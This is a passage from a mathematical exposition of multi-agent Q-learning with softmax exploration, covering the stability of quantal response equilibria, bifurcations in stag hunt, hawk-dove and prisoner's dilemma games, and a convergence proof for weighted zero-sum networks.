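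A rest point of such a system is stable if the diagonal entries have a negative sum and the determinant is positive. The sum is −(α₁ + α₂), which is always negative, and the determinant is α₁α₂(1 − pq). Stability therefore requires pq < 1, whatever the learning rates.

The convergence theorem of Leonardos and colleagues for zero-sum networks also still holds. Its proof uses a weighted sum of the agents' distances from equilibrium, and multiplying agent k's weight by Tₖ/αₖ cancels the missing factor of αₖ/Tₖ.

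With three agents, learning rates can determine whether play settles. In one example, two conformists and a contrarian each choose heads or tails. A conformist earns 1 for each other agent it matches and loses 1 for each it doesn't. The contrarian earns 1 for each conformist it differs from and loses 1 for each it matches. At T = 2/3, the only quantal response equilibrium (QRE) has all three agents choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

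If both conformists happen to lean towards heads, each makes heads more rewarding for the other, and they lean further. The contrarian moves towards tails, which draws the conformists back. This correction works only if it comes quickly enough. If the conformists have learning rate α and the contrarian has learning rate α_c, the linearised equations show that the equilibrium is stable when

α_c > α(1/T − 1).

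At T = 2/3, play returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance only if the contrarian learns more than half as fast as the conformists. It returns when all three players learn equally fast, but ends up in a permanent cycle when the contrarian learns at a quarter of the conformists' speed. When T is at least 1, play returns to the equilibrium whatever the learning rates.

Unequal rates can also help. Hussain and colleagues simulate a mismatching game in which three agents form a ring, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and that of the agent before it. In one version, an agent earns 1 for playing its first action against the other's second, 2 for playing its second action against the other's first, and 0 if the two match. In their simulations, higher exploration rates drive play to the QRE from all starting points. Adding the learning rates to the stability calculation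 gives the condition

1 + g³ < (α₁ + α₂ + α₃)(1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + 1/α₃),

where g = 3x(1 − x)/T and x is the probability of the first action at the QRE, the same for all three agents. At T = 0.3, x is 0.382 and g is 2.36, so the left side is 14.1. The right side has its smallest value, 9, when all agents learn equally fast, and the QRE is then unstable. If one agent learns ten times faster or ten times slower than the other two, the right side is 25.2 and the QRE is stable.

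### The exploration rate as a scale for payoffs

The equation contains payoffs only as differences divided by the exploration rate T, so doubling an agent's payoffs has the same effect as halving its T. A value such as T = 0.5 is therefore high if payoffs range from 0 to 1 and very low if they run into the hundreds. Adding a constant to all the payoffs in a column changes nothing, because it raises the rewards of all the agent's actions equally.

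Papers describe the case T = 0 in two ways because it can refer to two different limits. The payoff term has the factor α/T and the exploration term has the factor α. If T goes to 0 while α stays fixed, the payoff term grows without limit, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, switching almost at once when another action overtakes it. If α and T both go to 0 while their ratio stays fixed, only the payoff term remains. This gives the replicator equation, under which the agent's strategy changes smoothly. Sato and Crutchfield reach this equation by setting memory decay to zero, which means that a replicator learner never forgets.

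Changing the exploration rate T usually moves the rest points. Ordinary matching pennies is an exception, since at every T its QRE has both agents playing heads and tails with equal probability. The documentation of Gambit, a software package for game theory, includes an asymmetric version, which Ochs studied in 1995 and McKelvey and Palfrey reanalysed. The agent that wants to match earns 1.1141 if both play heads and 0.2785 if both play tails. The other agent earns 1.1141 if the coins differ. All other payoffs are zero.

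At the Nash equilibrium, the matching agent plays heads with probability 0.5 and its opponent plays heads with probability 0.2. The matching agent's higher payoff for heads doesn't affect its own equilibrium strategy, which only has to make the opponent indifferent between heads and tails. At T = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.607 and 0.278. A softmax agent plays heads more often than tails only if it expects a higher reward from heads, so here its own payoffs do affect its strategy.

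### Shrinking volume is not convergence

In log-ratio coordinates, a small cloud of starting points loses volume at a constant rate. For any number of agents, this rate is the sum of (nₖ − 1)αₖ, where nₖ is the number of actions of agent k. With two agents, two actions each and α = 0.1, the cloud loses half its area every 3.5 rounds.

Kianercy and Galstyan give the contraction rate as (n − 1)(T_X + T_Y) and conclude that exploration causes the contraction. But the exploration rates appear in this formula only because they measure time in units of T/α rounds. When time is counted in rounds, the contraction rate depends only on how fast the agents forget.

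The ring game at T = 0.3 shows why volume contraction doesn't guarantee convergence. If the three agents share a learning rate α, volume shrinks at rate 3α everywhere, including at the unstable QRE. Distances from the QRE shrink at rate 3.36α in one direction, while play spirals outwards at rate 0.18α in the other two, which gives a total of −3.36α + 2 × 0.18α = −3α. A small cloud of starting points around the QRE therefore flattens onto a surface and spreads out within it.

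Play can't follow a closed loop when two agents have two actions each. Play then moves in two dimensions, where a loop would enclose an area. Play that starts inside the loop can't cross it, so the enclosed area would have to stay the same, but the dynamics shrink every area. In three dimensions, a shrinking cloud of starting points can end up on a loop because a loop has no volume. The argument therefore doesn't rule out loops in larger games, where Sato and Crutchfield even found chaos.

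### Existence of rest points and behaviour near the boundary

The interior rest points are the QRE, and at least one exists whenever T is positive. The function that maps a strategy profile to each agent's softmax response is then continuous, and it maps the set of all strategy profiles, which is closed, bounded and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this function leaves at least one profile unchanged, and a profile that equals its own softmax response is a QRE. It lies in the interior because softmax never gives an action zero probability. The argument works for any finite game and for different exploration rates, but it doesn't establish that the QRE is unique or stable. The ring game at T = 0.3 has exactly one QRE, and agents with equal learning rates move away from it.

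The rest points on the boundary repel any agent that gives all its actions positive probability. Suppose that the rewards of an agent's actions never differ by more than D, whatever the others play. The target for the log-ratio of any two actions then lies between −D/T and D/T. In the long run, each of the agent's n actions has a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(D/T)),

apart from an error that decays exponentially.

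The return from the boundary is fast because log-ratios decay exponentially. Suppose α = 0.1 and an agent's target for the log-ratio of its worse action to its better one is −2. If the worse action starts with a probability of one in a million, its probability reaches 0.047 after 25 rounds. From one in a trillion, it takes 32 rounds. These times assume that the agent updates every Q-value at the same rate. In the plain algorithm, an agent could go a million rounds without trying such an action, and the action's Q-value would not change in the meantime.

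### How far a QRE is from a Nash equilibrium

At a QRE, rᵢ − T ln xᵢ has the same value for all of an agent's actions. Call it c, so that rᵢ = c + T ln xᵢ. The agent's average reward is c + T Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ, and its best action earns c + T max ln xᵢ. By switching to that action, the agent would gain exactly

T (max ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

The first term in the bracket is at most 0. The negative of the sum is the strategy's entropy, which is at most ln n. So no agent can gain more than T ln n.

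Hussain and colleagues derive the exact gain and its maximum over all strategies. Their formula for the maximum simplifies to T·W((n − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z)e^(W(z)) = z. For two actions the maximum is 0.278T, compared with 0.693T from the simpler bound. For ten actions it is 1.10T instead of 2.30T, and for a hundred it is 2.63T instead of 4.61T. If an agent plays all its actions with equal probability at the QRE, its gain is zero, because the actions all have the same payoff.

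Strategies can be far from a Nash equilibrium even when an agent could gain little by switching. If one action always has a payoff 0.01 higher than the other, an agent with T = 1 still plays the worse action with probability 0.4975. It could gain only 0.005 by always playing the better action, but in the Nash equilibrium it would never play the worse one.

### Cooperation by exploration in a prisoner's dilemma

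Kianercy and Galstyan use a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs from those given earlier. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 2 each. A defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability y, cooperating pays 3y and defecting pays 2 + 2y, so cooperating is worse by 2 − y. When both agents have the same exploration rate and cooperate with probability x, the condition for a QRE is

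ln(x/(1 − x)) = (x − 2)/T.

Solving this numerically gives the following values. The ceiling in the last column is 0.278T, the most an agent with two actions could gain at any QRE.

| T | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff | Gain from always defecting | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.422 | 2.178 | 0.666 | 1.392 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 2.090 | 0.509 | 0.557 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 2.018 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
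| 0.5 | 0.019 | 2.0003 | 0.037 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 2.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.056 |

Halving T from 1 to 0.5 makes cooperation about seven times less likely. The payoff disadvantage of cooperating is close to 2 in both cases, so the probability of cooperation falls roughly like e^(−2/T) as T decreases.

Exploration makes both agents better off here, because their average payoff is 2 + x², which exceeds the Nash payoff of 2 whenever they cooperate at all. Each agent gains more from the other's cooperation than it loses from its own. Either agent would still earn more by defecting, and their Q-values correctly rank defection higher, so they have not learned to cooperate in any useful sense.

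This game has only one QRE at any exploration rate. If one agent becomes more cooperative by some amount, the other's softmax response rises by less than a quarter of that amount. If there were two QRE, each agent's strategy would differ between them by less than a quarter as much as the other's, which cannot be true of both agents. Other games of this type can have more than one QRE. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) presents games such as the prisoner's dilemma that have a unique Nash equilibrium but several QRE at some exploration rates.

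### What happens as exploration goes to zero

If the exploration rates T in a sequence of QRE go to zero and the strategies approach a limit, that limit is a Nash equilibrium. The largest gain from deviating is at most T ln n, so it goes to zero along the sequence. Since payoffs depend continuously on the strategies, no agent can gain by deviating at the limit.

Some Nash equilibria are not limits of QRE. Suppose that two agents each get a payoff of 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone still gets 0. But A never gives a lower payoff than B, so a softmax agent plays A at least half the time at every T. QRE therefore cannot approach the equilibrium in which both choose B.

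In the stag hunt, all three Nash equilibria are limits of QRE as T goes to zero. McKelvey and Palfrey show how to select exactly one such limit in generic games, meaning all but exceptional payoff tables. When T is infinite, every agent plays all its actions with equal probability, and when T is large enough, there is only one QRE, close to those equal probabilities. Lowering T from there traces a curve of QRE called the principal branch, and the selected Nash equilibrium is its limit as T goes to zero.

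In the stag hunt, a QRE in which both agents hunt stag with probability x satisfies ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2)/T. The principal branch starts at x = 0.5 and, as T falls, passes through 0.402 at T = 2, 0.196 at T = 1 and 0.020 at T = 0.5. It ends where both agents hunt hare and earn 3, although both would earn 4 by hunting stag. The branch moves towards hare from the start because, against an opponent that chooses each action with equal probability, hunting hare earns 3 and hunting stag earns 2.5 on average. The QRE near the stag equilibrium appears only at lower exploration rates and is not connected to this branch.

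The curve may bend back, so that one has to raise T for a while to stay on it. In exceptional games it may also fork. For example, if two agents choose between two actions and each earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, choosing each action with probability 1/2 is a QRE at every T. Below T = 0.5, two more QRE branch off from it, one leading to each pure equilibrium, and because the game is symmetric there is no reason to prefer either. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* discusses the problems such bifurcations cause for McKelvey and Palfrey's procedure. Gambit follows branches numerically and can report either the limiting Nash equilibrium or the QRE along the way.

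Q-learners may not converge to the Nash equilibrium that the principal branch leads to. In the ring game, each agent plays its first action with probability 1/3 at that equilibrium. If the three agents learn equally fast, the QRE on the branch are unstable at every exploration rate T below about 0.356. Q-learners with a fixed T below this threshold would cycle, although a program that solves the equations can follow the branch to the Nash equilibrium.

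## Two agents with two actions: the case that is fully solved

When each of two agents has two actions, one number per agent describes everything. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the first and second agent play their first action, and let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) be the corresponding log-odds. If the agents share a learning rate α and one counts time in units of 1/α rounds, the Q-learning dynamics become

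du/dt = ay + b − u,

dv/dt = cx + d − v.

The coefficients come from the payoff matrices and the exploration rates. For the first agent,

a = (a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂)/T_X and b = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)/T_X,

and c and d follow in the same way from the second agent's own matrix and T_Y. The number b is the payoff advantage of the first agent's first action, in units of T_X, when the other agent always plays its second action. The number a is the amount by which that advantage changes when the other agent switches to its first action.

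### Why play cannot cycle

For positive exploration rates, every trajectory that starts in the interior approaches a rest point. The proof has two steps.

First, the log-odds stay bounded because they always move towards bounded targets. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory of a smooth flow in the plane with finitely many rest points approaches a rest point, a closed loop, or a loop made of several pieces, each running from one rest point to the next or back to the same one.

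The second step rules out both kinds of loop with the area argument given earlier. The area inside a loop would have to stay constant, but every area shrinks at a constant rate, given by the divergence of the flow:

∂(du/dt)/∂u + ∂(dv/dt)/∂v = −1 − 1 = −2.

With different learning rates, and time counted in rounds, −2 becomes −(α₁ + α₂) and the argument is unchanged.

Kianercy and Galstyan inferred convergence from the shrinking areas. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* describes their result as stated without proof and gives a proof along these lines. In the thesis *Learning against Learning*, Kaisers separately proved convergence for the version of Q-learning that divides each update by the frequency of the action.

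The proof requires both positive exploration and a two-dimensional system. Without exploration, the terms −u and −v disappear, the divergence is zero, and closed loops are possible. Larger games have more dimensions, and learning in them can converge to a cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) studies such cycles.

### Counting the rest points

At a rest point, u = ay + b and v = cx + d. Write s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves one equation in one unknown:

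u = F(u), where F(u) = b + a·s(d + c·s(u)).

The slope of F is ac·x(1 − x)·y(1 − y), which has the same sign as ac. If a and c have opposite signs, F falls as u rises, so there is exactly one solution. If they have the same sign, F is a rising S-shaped curve with a single inflection point, so a straight line can cross it up to three times.

| Signs of a and c | Incentives | Rest points | Example |
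|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | One agent gains by matching, the other by differing | 1 | Matching pennies |
| Both positive | Each agent's first action gains when the other plays its first action | 1 to 3 | Stag hunt |
| Both negative | Each agent's first action loses when the other plays its first action | 1 to 3 | Hawk–dove |

Swapping the labels of one agent's actions changes the sign of both a and c, so the last two rows are mathematically the same case. Games in the first row can be made zero-sum by multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive number and adding constants to the columns of the matrices.

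Three solutions are possible only if F is somewhere steeper than the line it crosses, which has slope 1. Since x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are at most 1/4, this requires ac > 16. Kianercy and Galstyan derive this bound for equal exploration rates, but the argument also holds for unequal ones. Having ac > 16 is not sufficient, because both products reach 1/4 only where both agents choose their two actions with equal probability, and the curve may not pass through such a point.

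The same slope determines stability. Small deviations from a rest point grow or shrink at rates given by the eigenvalues

λ = −1 ± √(ac·x(1 − x)·y(1 − y)).

If both eigenvalues have negative real parts, play returns to the rest point after a small disturbance. This happens whenever the slope of F there is below 1, which is the condition pq < 1 found earlier. When there are three rest points, the outer two are stable because the slope is below 1 at each of them. The slope is above 1 at the middle one, making it a saddle, which attracts play along one direction and repels it along another.

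*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* gives an equivalent test that needs no eigenvalues. A rest point is stable if slightly raising an agent's exploration rate moves that agent's rest-point strategy towards 1/2, and unstable if it moves the strategy away.

### Matching pennies and the appearance of a cycle

Kianercy and Galstyan use a version of matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If both agents have exploration rate T, then a = 2/T and c = −2/T, and the only rest point has both agents choosing evenly. The expression under the square root is −4/T² × 1/16 = −1/(4T²), so the eigenvalues are

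λ = −1 ± i/(2T).

The real part means small deviations shrink like e^(−t), with t in units of 1/α rounds. The imaginary part means play also rotates around the rest point, at angular speed 1/(2T). A full turn takes 4πT units of time, during which the deviation is multiplied by e^(−4πT).

| T | Length of a turn, in units of 1/α rounds | Deviation left after one turn | Deviation left after ten turns | Turns until 1% is left |
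|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.257 | 0.285 | 0.000003 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.882 | 0.285 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.988 | 0.882 | 366 |

At T = 0.01, a plot that covers five turns would end with 53% of the original deviation. Each turn would lie just inside the previous one, so the spiral could easily be mistaken for a family of closed loops. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that *An Evolutionary Dynamical Analysis of Multi-Agent Learning in Iterated Games* (Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel, 2005), an earlier study of Q-learners, mistook slow convergence for limit cycles in this way.

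Whether convergence is slow depends on how time is measured. For a given learning rate, a small deviation shrinks to 1% in about 4.6/α rounds at every value of T, though a lower T produces more turns within those rounds. In the rescaled equations, where the unit of time is T/α rounds, the same process takes about 4.6/T units, or 460 at T = 0.01.

A loop in a simulation can also be real, because agents that learn in steps can overshoot, as described earlier. With these payoffs and T = 0.01, the learning rate α must be below 0.0008 to avoid this, so even agents with α = 0.001 would spiral outwards. To identify the cause of a loop, one can reduce α and run the simulation for proportionally more rounds. A loop caused by the step size then turns into an inward spiral.

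Matching pennies is a poor game for estimating how much people or animals explore, since its rest point is the same at every T. Kianercy and Galstyan recommend coordination games for such experiments, because their rest points change much more with exploration.

### A stag hunt with a critical exploration rate

Their stag hunt has different payoffs from the one used so far. If both agents hunt stag, each earns 6, and an agent that hunts stag alone earns 0. An agent that hunts hare earns 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. For both agents a = 5/T and b = −2/T, and in the mixed Nash equilibrium each hunts stag with probability 2/5.

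The agents play the same strategy at every rest point of this game. If the first hunted stag more often than the second, then the second would face the more cooperative partner and its softmax response would be to hunt stag more often than the first, which is a contradiction. So one can set x = y and solve the rest-point equation for the exploration rate:

T = (5x − 2)/ln(x/(1 − x)).

The table lists the probability of hunting stag at each rest point.

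| T | Near hare (stable) | Middle (unstable) | Near stag (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.329 | 0.997 |
| 0.7 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.985 |
| 0.73 | None | None | 0.982 |
| 1 | None | None | 0.936 |
| 2 | None | None | 0.653 |

As T rises, the hare and middle rest points approach each other. They meet when the line is tangent to the curve, which requires T = 5x(1 − x) as well as the equation above. Solving the two equations numerically gives T = 0.726 and x = 0.176. The general bound ac ≥ 16 implies only that the critical T is at most 1.25.

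The meeting and disappearance of a stable and an unstable rest point is called a saddle-node bifurcation. At T = 0.72, a pair that mostly hunts hare can keep doing so forever, but at T = 0.73 it must end up hunting stag 98% of the time. Lowering T again would not bring the pair back to hare. Leonardos and Piliouras show that temporary exploration can thus select an equilibrium, which may be better or worse than the original one.

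Just above the critical T, the change takes a long time to start. At T = 0.73, near x = 0.18, the log-odds rise by only about 0.009 per unit of time. Agents that start near hare need roughly 57/α rounds to get past this bottleneck. With α = 0.01, that is about 5,700 rounds, and the agents would seem to have settled during that time.

Below the critical T, the outcome depends on the starting point. If both agents start with the same strategy at T = 0.5, they end near stag when their initial probability of hunting it is above 0.329, and near hare when it is lower. With almost no exploration, the threshold is 0.4. Exploration therefore favours stag in this game even when T is too low to eliminate the hare outcome.

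### Risk dominance

The surviving rest point is near stag because stag is risk-dominant, not because it has the highest payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, an action is risk-dominant if it earns more than the other against an opponent that chooses each action with equal probability. Against such an opponent, stag earns 3 on average and hare earns 2.5. At high T the agents choose almost evenly, so they come to prefer the risk-dominant action as T falls.

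In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3, hare is risk-dominant, and the stag rest point disappears when T rises to 0.321. Two agents that hunt stag 88% of the time just below this rate hunt it only about 0.2% of the time just above it, although both would be better off if they both hunted stag.

If the agents have different payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone is larger. Kianercy and Galstyan print this inequality backwards, which would make hare risk-dominant in their stag hunt, but their verbal definition for symmetric games is correct.

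Risk dominance is a less reliable guide when the agents favour different equilibria. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* shows that in such coordination games, the branch the first agent follows as its exploration rate falls can depend on the second agent's exploration rate. The first agent follows the branch towards the second agent's preferred equilibrium if the second agent explores little, and the branch towards its own preferred equilibrium if the second agent's exploration rate is above a threshold.

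### Games where the branch forks

In the hawk–dove game, an agent can be aggressive (hawk) or peaceful (dove). With Kianercy and Galstyan's payoffs, two hawks get −3 each, two doves get 0 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove −1. In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because swapping the agents' roles turns one into the other.

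At high T there is one rest point, where both agents play hawk with the same probability. This rest point exists at every T, but it becomes unstable when T falls below 0.729, at which point the probability is 0.416. Two stable rest points then branch off from it in a pitchfork bifurcation. At T = 0.5, one agent plays hawk with probability 0.851 and the other with 0.043, and which agent plays hawk more often depends on small initial differences. Unlike in the stag hunt, the new rest points first appear next to the old one, so a slow change in T causes no jump.

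A pitchfork occurs only when the two equilibria are exactly balanced. For symmetric rest points with positive a, Kianercy and Galstyan plot the region of the (a, b) plane where there are three rest points. It is a wedge whose tip, called a cusp, is at a = 4, b = −2. Lowering T multiplies a and b by the same factor, so a game moves away from the origin along a straight line. Only games whose mixed equilibrium is at exactly 1/2 pass through the tip and have a pitchfork. All other coordination games that reach the wedge enter through a side, where two new rest points appear away from the existing one. A small change in payoffs can therefore turn a pitchfork into a saddle-node bifurcation next to an unbroken branch.

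### Three rest points with one Nash equilibrium

In the stag hunt and hawk–dove, the three rest points correspond to three Nash equilibria. Kianercy and Galstyan also found that learning can have three rest points in some games with only one Nash equilibrium, at intermediate levels of exploration.

One example uses ratios from their paper, b/a = 0.1 and d/c = −0.8, with simple payoffs:

| Agent | First action, by the other's action | Second action, by the other's action |
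|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Second agent | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |

The first agent's first action is always better than its second. The second agent should play its own first action only if the first agent plays its first action more than 80% of the time. Both agents therefore play their first action in the unique Nash equilibrium.

Let T_X = 0.4 and T_Y = 0.05. At one stable rest point, the agents play their first actions with probabilities 0.929 and 0.930, close to the Nash equilibrium. At the other, the probabilities are 0.568 and 0.010. The first agent's advantage from its better action is then about 0.11, which is small compared with T_X, so it explores a lot. This exploration makes the second agent prefer the safe payoff of 0.8, which keeps the first agent's advantage small. The third rest point, at 0.782 and 0.411, is unstable.

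With T_Y = 0.05, there are three rest points when T_X is between 0.237 and 0.479. Below this range, the first agent plays its better action so reliably that the second gives up the safe payoff. Above it, the first agent plays too randomly for the second to risk giving up that payoff. As T_Y goes to zero, the ends of the range approach 0.1/ln 4 ≈ 0.072 and 1.1/ln 4 ≈ 0.793, which match two thresholds in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*. When T_Y exceeds roughly 0.10, the extra rest points disappear at every T_X.

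This can also happen when both agents have the same exploration rate, although Kianercy and Galstyan conclude that it cannot. The equations depend only on each agent's payoffs divided by its exploration rate, so multiplying the second agent's payoffs by 8 and raising T_Y from 0.05 to 0.4 leaves the equations unchanged. The game still has one Nash equilibrium and three rest points, and both agents now explore at a rate of 0.4. Kianercy and Galstyan make the error in a footnote, where they derive a quadratic equation for the critical T but overlook the case in which it has two positive solutions. In that case, there can be three rest points between two critical rates.

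Even a symmetric prisoner's dilemma can behave this way, as *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* also found. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4.01 and the cooperator gets 0. At T = 0.05, the symmetric rest point, where both agents cooperate with probability 0.10, is unstable. There are two stable rest points, and at each of them one agent cooperates with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.0001.

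This happens because cooperating against a defector earns only 0.01 less than defecting, a fifth of T, so an exploring agent facing a defector chooses both actions almost equally often. Against an agent that cooperates 45% of the time, defecting earns 0.46 more than cooperating, about nine times T, so the other agent almost always defects. The agent that often cooperates gets an average payoff of about 0.006 and the other gets about 1.81, although both have the same payoff matrix, learning rate and exploration rate. Such unequal outcomes occur for T between about 0.002 and 0.166. In the prisoner's dilemmas discussed earlier, cooperating against a defector earns 1 or 2 less than defecting, and there is only one rest point at any common T.

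### ε-greedy learners in the prisoner's dilemma

These dynamics converge in two-action games, but not all forms of Q-learning do. Gomes and Kowalczyk derived equations for agents with ε-greedy choice in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning* (2009). In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (2010), Wunder, Littman and Babes worked out how these agents behave in all two-player, two-action games without tied payoffs.

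In the example prisoner's dilemma, each agent's payoff is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With ε = 0.1, each agent plays the action with the higher Q-value 95% of the time. While that action is cooperation for both agents, cooperating yields 2.85 on average and defecting yields 3.85. Each agent occasionally defects, so its Q-value for defecting slowly rises until, for one agent, it exceeds the Q-value for cooperating. That agent immediately switches to defecting 95% of the time.

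The other agent's Q-values then fall until they are level, and that agent alternates between its actions. Later it also defects for a while, which lowers the first agent's Q-values. If both agents rank cooperation first again, frequent updates raise the Q-value of cooperation back towards 2.85, while the Q-value of defection hardly changes because the agents rarely defect. The cycle then starts over.

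In the simulation by Wunder and colleagues, this continued without repeating exactly, and the agents' payoffs averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. They describe the pattern as chaotic. Agents that start with low Q-values instead settle on mutual defection.

Proof sketches support the following rule: ε-greedy agents always settle if no pair of actions gives both of them a higher payoff than the Nash equilibrium does (with several equilibria, than the one with the lowest payoffs). Matching pennies meets this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, which is similar to hawk–dove, convergence depends on the initial Q-values. In some games without a pure equilibrium, ε-greedy agents never settle. Softmax agents that follow the Q-learning dynamics settle in all of these games.

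Kianercy and Galstyan attribute the difference to the sudden switches between strategies. But Wunder and colleagues' agents also differ in that they update only the value of the action they have just played. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) found in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that this can prevent convergence even under softmax choice.

Their agents use the full Q-learning update, which adds γ times the agent's highest Q-value to each reward, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. If both Q-values receive this addition at the same rate, it cancels out of their difference, and the two equations for u and v still hold. If the agent updates only the Q-value of the action it plays, the action it plays more often receives the addition sooner. One then has to follow all four Q-values, and in four dimensions a loop need not enclose an area that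 the flow preserves.

Goll and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, at T = 1 and α = 0.01. The two-variable dynamics have a single stable rest point, where each agent cooperates with probability 0.227. In the four-variable model, this rest point is stable for γ up to about 0.75. Above that, agents that start with different strategies settle into a lasting oscillation. In one simulation with γ = 0.8, the agents cooperated for about two million rounds before they moved away from cooperation and eventually began to oscillate.

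With γ = 0, however, their softmax agents settled around the rest point. The ε-greedy agents that Wunder and colleagues simulated, also with γ = 0, kept cycling. Both sets of agents updated only the action they played, and the payoffs were similar, so the sudden switches that Kianercy and Galstyan blamed are the more likely cause of the ε-greedy cycles.

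## Opposed interests: convergence in zero-sum games and networks

In a zero-sum game, the agents' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so an agent can gain only what others lose. For two agents with two actions each, the area argument shows that play settles whenever both explore. That argument fails with more agents or more actions, but zero-sum games have another useful property that holds for games of any size. This property is easiest to see when the agents don't explore.

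### Circling without exploration

Let α and T go to zero with their ratio fixed, which gives the replicator equation. Suppose the game has an interior Nash equilibrium (p, q), in which both agents play all their actions with positive probability. The KL divergence

KL(p‖x) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ)

measures how far the first agent's strategy x is from p. It is zero only at x = p and grows without limit as x gives up an action that p uses. If one measures time in units that remove the factor α/T, ln xᵢ changes at rate rᵢ − r̄, and therefore

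d/dt KL(p‖x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = (x − p)·Ay.

The second agent's matrix is B = −Aᵀ, so its divergence changes at rate −(y − q)·Aᵀx. The two rates add up to x·Aq − p·Ay. At an interior equilibrium each agent is indifferent between its actions, so both terms equal the first agent's equilibrium payoff for all x and y. The terms cancel, and the sum of the two divergences is constant.

In matching pennies, this means the product x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) stays constant. If play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the product is 0.04. When x reaches 0.5, y must be 0.8 or 0.2, so the first agent's divergence has fallen from 0.223 to 0 and the second agent's has risen from 0 to 0.223. Play follows a closed curve around the equilibrium forever.

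*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves the conservation law for two-player zero-sum games and a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. In larger games, the law keeps play away from the boundary but doesn't force it onto a closed curve. Since volume in log-ratios is also constant, a theorem of Poincaré implies that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove this for zero-sum networks with an interior equilibrium. They establish exact loops only for a single population with three actions, and in two-agent rock-paper-scissors the motion can be chaotic. According to *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020), the expected time to return is exponential in the number of agents.

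Without an interior equilibrium, play moves towards the boundary. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth action, fork, to rock-paper-scissors, which loses 10 against each of the others. If a population starts with equal shares of all four actions, fork dies out and play converges to the equilibrium. If the shares of rock and paper are slightly unequal at the start, fork still dies out, but play ends up circling among the other three actions.

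### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues covers polymatrix games, the networks of two-player games introduced earlier. Such a network is weighted zero-sum if there are positive weights wₖ with

Σₖ wₖuₖ(x) = 0 for every strategy profile x.

The games between individual pairs need not be zero-sum, as long as the weighted total is. With two agents, the weights allow one agent to play for higher stakes than the other. Asymmetric Matching Pennies is an example:

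| Own action | First agent, by the other's action (heads, tails) | Second agent, by the other's action (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2, −2 | −4, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 2 | 4, −4 |

In every outcome, the first agent's payoff plus half the second agent's is zero. At the Nash equilibrium, the first agent plays heads with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Leonardos and colleagues print the first column of the second agent's matrix with the signs reversed, but the matrix above has the signs that fit their stated weights and equilibrium.

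By the theorem, if every agent in such a network has a positive exploration rate, there is exactly one QRE, and play converges to it exponentially fast from every interior starting point. This holds for any number of agents and actions, even if the original game has infinitely many Nash equilibria.

The theorem needs the network structure. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other players' payoffs. The stag hunt with such a bystander still has several rest points at low exploration rates. The theorem doesn't apply because the bystander's payoff depends jointly on both hunters' actions and is not a sum of one term per neighbour.

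### The proof

Let p be a QRE, which exists by Brouwer's theorem. With the factor αₖ/Tₖ kept in the equation, the same calculation as before gives

d/dt KL(pₖ‖xₖ) = (αₖ/Tₖ)(xₖ − pₖ)·[rₖ(x) − Tₖ ln xₖ].

At the QRE, rₖ(p) − Tₖ ln pₖ is the same number for all of agent k's actions. The entries of xₖ − pₖ add up to zero, so their product with this constant vector is zero, and one can subtract it inside the bracket:

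d/dt KL(pₖ‖xₖ) = (αₖ/Tₖ){(xₖ − pₖ)·[rₖ(x) − rₖ(p)] − TₖJₖ},

where Jₖ = (xₖ − pₖ)·(ln xₖ − ln pₖ). Writing this out shows that Jₖ = KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ), which is positive unless xₖ = pₖ.

The next step is to add up the agents' divergences with weights that cancel the factors in front:

V = Σₖ wₖ(Tₖ/αₖ) KL(pₖ‖xₖ).

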